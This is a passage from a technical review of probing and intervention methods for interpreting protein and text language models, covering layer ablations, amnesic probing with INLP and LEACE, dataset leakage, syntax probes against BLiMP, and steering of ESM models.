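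In nearly all models, the early layers' vectors stayed very similar to the originals after retraining, while the middle and late layers changed more. This fits Joeres and colleagues' finding that extra training moves the most useful layer towards the end of the model. The method that needs less computation gave lower probe scores overall but kept the same general pattern.

### Skipping layers and reading predictions early

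In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied how models use their depth to make their own predictions. They tested 26 variants from seven families: ESM-2, ESM3, Profluent-E1, DPLM, DPLM2, ProGen2 and ProGen3. The DPLM models learn to restore corrupted sequences in several steps, and ESM3 and DPLM2 can also take a protein's structure as input.

They first skipped one layer at a time, setting hₗ = hₗ₋₁ so that the layer added nothing. In the autoregressive models, they skipped the layer only up to a random position and measured how much the later positions changed. In the other models, they skipped it for some residues and measured the change at masked residues elsewhere. In most models, skipping an early or middle layer had a large effect, while skipping a late one had a small effect. This difference grew with model size in ESM-2, and in the 15-billion-parameter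 version, many layers in the second half had little effect. The difference did not grow with size in ProGen3, where each token passes through only some of the network's parameters.

Late layers may still matter, because this test measures only effects on other residues and so misses a layer that prepares a residue's own vector for the final prediction. Each test also used only 40 proteins.

Next, Siji and colleagues read a prediction from every layer, using a small linear map fitted to each one. The predicted probabilities gradually approached the final ones, and they conclude that late layers mainly refine the model's confidence. In the larger ESM-2 models, however, agreement with the final choice of amino acid rose most in the last layers, so these layers must still change many predictions.

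Finally, they tested how well each layer predicts the effects of mutations, using 217 sets of laboratory measurements from the ProteinGym benchmark. For ESM-2, they masked the mutated position and calculated

score = log p(mutant amino acid) − log p(original amino acid),

adding up the scores if there were several mutations. A model that finds the mutant much less likely than the original predicts a harmful mutation. No probe learns from the measurements. In ESM-2, performance improved little over the first half of the layers. In versions with 650 million parameters or more, it was already strong by the middle, and the final layers added little.

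The method may partly explain the weak results of early layers. In this test, Siji and colleagues applied the model's standard output step to every layer, although training had fitted it only to the last. The test would miss information that earlier layers encode in a different form.

By contrast, Joeres and colleagues found that probes trained to predict the fluorescence of mutants were most accurate on shallow layers. They suggest that a probe can rely on local sequence context, which is already available in early layers. The probability score uses the model's training objective, so it benefits from the layers that specialise in predicting residues. The best layer for predicting mutation effects therefore depends on whether the user has measurements to train a probe on.

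### The exception of ESM3

In ESM3, by contrast, mutation scores stayed almost flat over the first 60% of the layers and improved mainly after that. Skipping a layer in the first half had relatively little effect.

Siji and colleagues looked for the reason by giving ESM3 either the sequence or the structure of the same protein and comparing the resulting vectors. In the first 60% of the layers, the sequence and structure vectors were very similar across many pairs of layers, and after that they diverged sharply. ESM3 may therefore use its early layers to convert sequence and structure into a common form, and its later layers for most of the prediction.

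The timing is consistent with a causal link, but the comparison does not show one. DPLM2 also handles both kinds of input, and it has neither the sharp transition nor the late improvement. It began as a trained sequence model and uses the same output step for sequence and structure, which may explain the difference. Only the smallest ESM3 model is public, so Siji and colleagues could not check whether larger versions behave the same way.

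### Related proteins in training and test sets

Evolution and laboratory mutation both produce families of similar sequences. If a random split puts close relatives in both the training and test sets, a probe can score well by recognising the family or copying the label of a near-identical protein.

The GB1 data is an extreme case because it covers about 149,000 of the 160,000 possible combinations of amino acids at four positions. If a random 80% were used for training, a typical test variant would differ at only one position from about 57 training variants. A high score would show that the probe can fill gaps among known mutants, but not that it can predict a new kind of mutation or protein.

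Other datasets contain fewer independent examples than their size suggests. When Joeres and colleagues grouped sequences at 40% similarity, the 54,000 fluorescent proteins formed a single group, and the 118,000 stability measurements on mutants of natural proteins formed 63. But about 15,000 proteins of known structure formed nearly 14,000 groups. For judging how far a result applies to new proteins, the number of groups is a better guide than the number of sequences.

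A strict split keeps each group entirely in the training set or the test set. To build their dataset, Pan and colleagues first split the proteins by group, then found the closest training protein for each test protein. If the two had the same label, they moved the test protein into the training set, and they repeated this twice. Copying the label of the closest training protein would therefore give the wrong answer for the remaining test proteins, which partly explains the low retrieval scores. This also makes the test harder than ordinary use, where a close relative often has the right label.

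Leakage can also affect which layer looks best, because a layer that makes a sequence easy to recognise gives a probe more chance to copy labels from the training set. Similarly, a layer can score higher on parts of speech because word identity is easy to read from it. Joeres and colleagues found similar profiles for pairs of tasks that used different splits of the same dataset, so leakage may change the height of a curve more than the position of its peak. But the paired tasks also had different labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leakage.

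### Amino acid composition and species

Averaging creates a shortcut that does not exist for single residues. If layer 0 contains no information about position, the average vector of a protein is

h̄₀ = Σₐ fₐ eₐ

where fₐ is the share of the protein's residues that are amino acid a, and eₐ is the embedding of that amino acid. The average depends only on the protein's composition. It would be identical for a shuffled sequence, which would almost certainly not fold in the same way. Any score at layer 0 therefore measures how much composition alone reveals, and a fair claim about a later layer should start from that baseline.

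Amino acid composition matters especially for melting temperature. The Meltome Atlas contains about 30,000 proteins from 13 species, chosen to cover a wide range of living temperatures. Proteins from heat-loving species melt at higher temperatures and also differ in composition. When Joeres and colleagues used nearest-neighbour probes, this was their only dataset where the first layer did not score worst. Scores fell sharply after the first 10% of the depth. They attribute this pattern to composition being most accessible in shallow layers. The last layer is again closely tied to amino acid identity.

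This may also explain many of the cases in which the last layer was best. With linear probes, 15 of these 39 cases came from predicting melting temperature or species in the Meltome Atlas. Without these two tasks, the last layer was best in 24 of 160 cases, or 15%.

A probe that detects only the species can look like a good predictor of stability. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of proteins from two species, with average melting temperatures of 45 °C and 80 °C and a standard deviation of 6 °C within each. A probe that predicts the species average for every protein reaches an overall correlation of 0.95, but cannot rank proteins from the same species by stability. Measuring the correlation within each species would reveal this. In the results of Joeres and colleagues, the curves for melting temperature and species were similar (an average correlation of 0.85), which would be expected if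 the temperature probes relied partly on species.

### What averaging hides

Averaging dilutes longer stretches of sequence as well as single mutations. The signals that direct a protein to a compartment of the cell are often at one end of the chain. A signal of 25 residues would make up 4.5% of the average for a protein of 557 residues, the mean length in Joeres and colleagues' location data. Li and colleagues kept both ends when they shortened proteins that were too long for their model, but they still averaged over all the remaining residues.

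For mutants, the relevant residues may be even fewer. The GB1 measurements depend on how four positions interact, while the average covers all 56. To check whether averaging obscures the interaction, a researcher could give the probe only the vectors of those four positions and repeat the comparison at every layer. When the relevant positions are unknown, the probe can learn how much weight to give each residue, but this adds capacity and may need more data. Li and colleagues tried learned weights with a small nonlinear network on the last layer, and this did worse than a linear probe on the plain average for almost all tasks.

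## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

If a linear probe can read parts of speech from layer 6 of BERT, it is tempting to conclude that BERT works out grammar there and relies on it. That conclusion combines three separate claims:

- **Readability:** a probe can predict the property from the hidden states of layer 6.
- **Use:** the model's output would change if those hidden states no longer contained the property.
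- **Computation:** layer 6 itself produces the information, instead of passing on what earlier layers added to the residual stream.

A probe's score is evidence only for readability. To test the other two claims, a researcher must intervene by changing a hidden state or switching off part of the network, then measure the effect. Only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed use interventional methods.

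### Properties that the training task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they kept the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help a network choose an answer. They made similar datasets with only singular subjects and only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on random samples of equal size from the full dataset.

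The table shows probe accuracy on sentence vectors from one of the recurrent networks. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Probes could read a property almost equally well whether or not it was useful for the task. The probes' scores cannot come from memorising words, because the words that carried the property differed between the probes' training and test data.

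Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. When the same type of network started with random embeddings, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, accuracy was similar whether or not tense had varied in training.

In a simpler experiment, the networks compared the first letters of two strings made of "a" and "b". Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it far more often than by chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but retained less information about the "c", which suggests that networks keep irrelevant details when they have capacity to spare.

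These experiments show that a probe can find a property that is not useful for the task, but they do not show how common this is in language models. The networks were not transformers, and tense is far more useful for predicting words than for comparing two past-tense sentences.

### Amnesic probing

To test whether a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it from BERT-base's hidden states and measured the damage to word prediction. The procedure has five steps:

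1. Fit a linear probe that predicts the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Pass the altered hidden states to the rest of the model and measure how often it predicts the right word.
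5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original hidden states and compare the damage.

For a single direction w, the removal in step 2 is

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

If h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 1), then w · h = 7 and ‖w‖² = 2, so h′ = (−0.5, 0.5). After the removal, w · h′ is zero for every hidden state, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. A new probe may still find the property along other directions, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the procedure.

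The table shows the results for masked words at BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted 57.0% of the words correctly in the dataset used for the first three properties and 57.7% in the dataset used for the others.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
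| Part of speech, 45 classes | 78.3 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named entity | 90.7 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The clearest evidence that BERT uses a property is for the 12 parts of speech, where removing the directions that encode them lowered accuracy by 24 points and removing random directions lowered it by only 2. The result for dependency labels is uninformative because the test removed 820 directions, more than the 768 numbers in a hidden state, which erased all the information in it. Phrase boundaries were easy for a probe to read, but removing them barely lowered accuracy. BERT may have finished using them in earlier layers.

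The errors also suggest that BERT uses part-of-speech information mainly to predict function words. Removing it cut accuracy from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT often predicted a content word where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and".

Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it (a rank correlation of 0.085, measured with the words visible to BERT). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six properties a rank correlation must reach nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant, and the number of removed directions differed greatly between properties. The phrase boundaries are a more convincing example of a high probe score without evidence of use.

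### Removing too much or too little

Removing a property can also remove features that merely correlate with it. For example, a word's position in the sentence is related to its grammatical role. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its output step. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy on masked words rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. This is only limited reassurance, because BERT normally has to guess a hidden word's part of speech. Supplying the correct answer could therefore hide other losses.

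INLP can also remove too little. It removes only what a linear probe can find, so the model may still have access to the property in a nonlinear form.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class:

wᵢ = μᵢ − μ_rest

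where μᵢ is the average hidden state of class i and μ_rest is the average of all the others. LEACE also uses the labels to remove a small set of directions, and it comes with a proof that it removes all linear information about the property. Each method needed 12 to 45 directions, compared with 240 to 779 for INLP.

The table gives BERT's word accuracy when it could see the words, which was 94.1% before any removal. The figures in brackets are the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead.

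| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP's targeted removal, so the INLP results provide no evidence that BERT uses those properties. The original experiment found a clear effect for the 45 parts of speech, but INLP depends on random starting values and needed to remove more directions in the repetition. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal.

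With the newer methods, BERT still appears to use all three properties, but to depend on them much less than the original experiment suggested. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original. The true drop is uncertain, since INLP may overstate it because it destroys unrelated information, and the newer methods may understate it if they leave nonlinear traces. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report only one run of each experiment, though they saw similar results in other runs.

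### Probe scores and grammatical judgements

If models rely on the syntax trees that probes find, models whose trees are easier for a probe to read might also judge grammar better. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. The test used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

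They trained three syntax probes on each model:

- Hewitt and Manning's structural probe for distances in the syntax tree.
- An orthogonal version, which rotates the vector space and then rescales each axis.
- A head-word probe, which predicts the word that each word depends on.

They subtracted each word's embedding from its hidden states to reduce the influence of word meaning, and selected layers by their scores on the Penn Treebank. In most models, the best layer was in the first half of the network.

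Better hidden states could improve both probe scores and grammatical judgements even if syntax doesn't link the two. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that predicts the distance between the GloVe vectors (static word embeddings) of two words with the same part of speech. This requires no knowledge of sentence structure. A control probe is different from a control task, which uses random labels.

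For each syntax probe, they fitted a line across the models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probe score

| Syntax probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of the slopes was statistically significant. The probe score explained an estimated 5% or less of the variation in BLiMP accuracy (adjusted R²). Adding the control probe's score did not reveal a relationship with syntax.

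When the researchers analysed BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena separately, the structural and orthogonal probes significantly predicted accuracy only for agreement between a pronoun and its noun, as in "Many girls insulted themselves". But the control probe, which had not learned any grammar, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about equally well. The researchers therefore warn that the single positive result for syntax may be a coincidence.

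A whole syntax tree contains many links that don't matter for a particular judgement. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", a model has to connect "aggravate" with "prints" to reject "aggravates". Agarwal and colleagues tested such critical links in four difficult sets of sentence pairs, checking whether the structural probe found the link in the correct sentence and whether the model judged the pair correctly. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

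Unrelated outcomes could easily match that often. If the probe found 70% of the links and the model independently passed 70% of the pairs, the two results would match in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases.

Comparing whole trees within each model gave a similar result. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly better trees for the pairs they passed than for those they failed.

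These results show that a syntax probe's score cannot replace a test of grammatical ability. Models may still use syntax trees, however. If all 32 models encode trees well enough for BLiMP's sentences, more readable trees would not help further, and the remaining differences between models could come from vocabulary or other skills. A model might also use the correct link between subject and verb in a form that the probe misses, since a noun between the two can cause such probes to make errors.

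The comparison across models also has limited statistical power. The structural probe's slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, a model with a 10-point higher tree score would be 3 points more accurate on BLiMP. Many of the models belong to the same families, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

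Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models. They cite Tucker and colleagues (2021), who altered syntactic information that probes had identified and sometimes changed the model's behaviour as expected, but not consistently across models or probes. Graichen and colleagues describe an intervention that gave clearer evidence for a narrower property. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) pushed Gemma 2B's internal activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones, and the predicted verb switched between singular and plural. This is evidence that the model uses that signal for agreement, whether or not a probe could recover the whole syntax tree.

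### Probes that outperform prompts

A probe can also find information that a model does not seem to use when someone asks for it. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, tested Llama 3 models on rhetorical parallels in 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded", which share a structure. The task is to rank phrases by how closely they parallel a given phrase. The score is 1 if all the true parallels come first.

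For the instruction-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, a probe scored 0.93 and prompting scored only 0.18. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rhetorical structure but cannot access it when prompted.

The study's distance baseline undermines this interpretation. Parallel phrases are usually close together, and ranking candidates by distance alone scored 0.98, higher than the probe. The probe's vectors came from a run over the whole sermon, so they could encode each phrase's position. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove such clues. The gap between the probe and prompting may therefore show only that the probe had positional information and the prompted model did not. The same doubt applies to the probe's scores across layers, which rise from about 0.74 in the first three layers to a peak of 0.93 to 0.94 near the middle.

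The second task was to match short stories that illustrate the same proverb. The stories are separate texts, so distance does not help to match them. The probe and the prompted Llama models both scored about 0.35, so probing no longer had an advantage. The probe did about equally well at every layer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 when prompted, so stronger models can do the task.

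### Editing protein models

The simplest intervention for contact prediction is to change the input, as Zhang and colleagues did by replacing single residues. Their results show that ESM-2 uses the relationship between residues in contact, but do not locate it in a particular layer.

*Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (2026) describes a more drastic change, which consistently swaps the amino acid labels. A co-evolution model refitted to a relabelled alignment can still recover the contacts, since it relies only on which positions vary together. Protein language models fail to predict the contacts after relabelling, which fits the view that their predictions depend on learned combinations of particular amino acids. But relabelled sequences look nothing like natural proteins, so the change may disrupt much more than contact prediction.

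Other interventions edit hidden states, often with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) edits such features in layer 36, the last layer of ESM-2 3B, to control properties of the structure that ESMFold predicts. ESMFold normally receives all of ESM-2's layers, but in this experiment it receives only the edited one. Any change in the predicted structure shows that ESMFold responds to the feature, but not that ESM-2 uses it for its own predictions, because the edit comes after ESM-2's last layer.

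Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, instead edited layer 4 of the six-layer ESM-2 8M and let the model generate new residues. For hydrophobicity, which measures how strongly a protein repels water, they took the average hidden state of the top quarter of proteins and subtracted that of the bottom quarter. With this direction v scaled to the typical length of a hidden state, the edit is

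h′ = ‖h‖ (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

where α sets the strength and the rescaling keeps the vector's original length. They did the same for electrical charge and instability, each time editing and regenerating 10% of the residues over 30 rounds.

This simple edit had little effect except at the greatest strength. Hinjos and Urcelay then added a network, trained on real ESM-2 hidden states, that moved each edited vector back towards those ESM-2 normally produces. With this network, all three properties changed in the intended direction at most strengths. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a property, because the edit may have produced a vector that the model cannot process normally.

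The edit's success is also limited evidence that the model has biological knowledge. The researchers calculated all three properties directly from the amino acid sequence, so the edit may only have made certain residues more likely.

For each structural motif, Hinjos and Urcelay chose the feature that best detected it and set that feature to a high value. Only helices became reliably more common. A feature's accuracy as a detector did not predict whether activating it would produce the motif. The best detector, for a motif called a zinc finger, had an F1 score of 0.907, but activating it never produced a zinc finger. Hinjos and Urcelay suggest that a helix depends on a short stretch of sequence, whereas the other motifs need distant residues to fit together. A feature may also respond after the model has recognised a motif without helping to create one.

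Many of the generated sequences were also unlikely to fold well. The procedure rewrote so much of each protein that ESMFold's confidence scores fell to a similar mediocre level with and without the correcting network.

A neuron can detect a pattern and still hinder the prediction that relies on it. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how ESM3 and ESMC predict residues in repeated segments of a protein, and found that many of the neurons that detected repeats inhibited the prediction.

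### Readable layers and layers that matter

The layers where a property is easiest to read are often not the ones where removing it does the most damage. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from one layer of BERT-base at a time, let the remaining layers run, and compared the loss in word accuracy with that from random removal:

| Property and input | Where a probe reads it well | Where removal hurts most |
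|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, masked words | Only towards the last layers | Around layer 3, and layer 12 |
| Part of speech, visible words | All layers (above 80%) | Layer 11 |

With visible words, removing part of speech at layer 11 lowered the score by 41 points. By contrast, Tenney and colleagues placed part of speech at the beginning of BERT's pipeline. For masked words, removing named entities lowered the score most at layer 4, and removing phrase boundaries lowered it most at layers 5 to 7. So phrase boundaries had some effect at earlier layers, though they seemed unimportant at the last one. The effect was small for the start of a phrase.

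Later layers can restore a property removed from an earlier one, so the layer where removal does the most damage may not be the one where BERT normally uses the property most. When the input words were unmasked, removing part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for removal from a layer in the second half. Late removal may do more damage partly because fewer layers remain to restore the information.

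Masked words showed the opposite pattern. After removal at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common class. Later layers can therefore need information that a probe reads poorly in early layers. These results all depend on INLP, which may also have removed other information.

Protein models show a similar mismatch. Probe scores for secondary structure keep rising into the late layers, but in most of Siji and colleagues' tests, skipping a late layer had little effect on other residues.

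In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) traced a single prediction through ESM-2 8M in more detail. Cells start building proteins with the amino acid methionine but often remove it later. When the researchers masked the first residue of 500 proteins that begin with a different amino acid, the model still predicted methionine for most of them, because it had learned that methionine usually comes first.

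They then switched off each attention and feed-forward module one at a time, only at the masked position. Only attention in layer 6, the last layer, was widely necessary. Switching it off changed the prediction in 91% of the sequences. Most of the effect came from one head, which reads a marker at the start of the sequence and adds a signal for methionine.

That head relies on a head in layer 1, which helps form the query that the layer 6 head uses to find the marker. When the researchers kept only the layer 6 head, the model predicted methionine in 5% of cases. Keeping only the layer 1 head gave 50%, and keeping both gave 100%. Adding the two heads' separate outputs at the end gave only 15%, so they have to work in sequence.

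Signals from other parts of the model can outweigh this one. If a run of the amino acid alanine follows the masked position, the signal for alanine grows with the length of the run, while the signal for methionine stays almost constant. After nine or ten alanines, the model predicts alanine instead of methionine. A test that counts only changed answers can therefore miss a component that contributes to a prediction without determining it.

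Intervening at more positions also changed which layers appeared to matter. When Jedryszek and Crook switched modules off at every position, the feed-forward networks in layers 1, 2 and 4 were also necessary, because they prepare the marker and the masked token for the last layer. Intervening only at the masked position would have made layer 6 seem responsible for almost the whole prediction, although the computation begins in layer 1.
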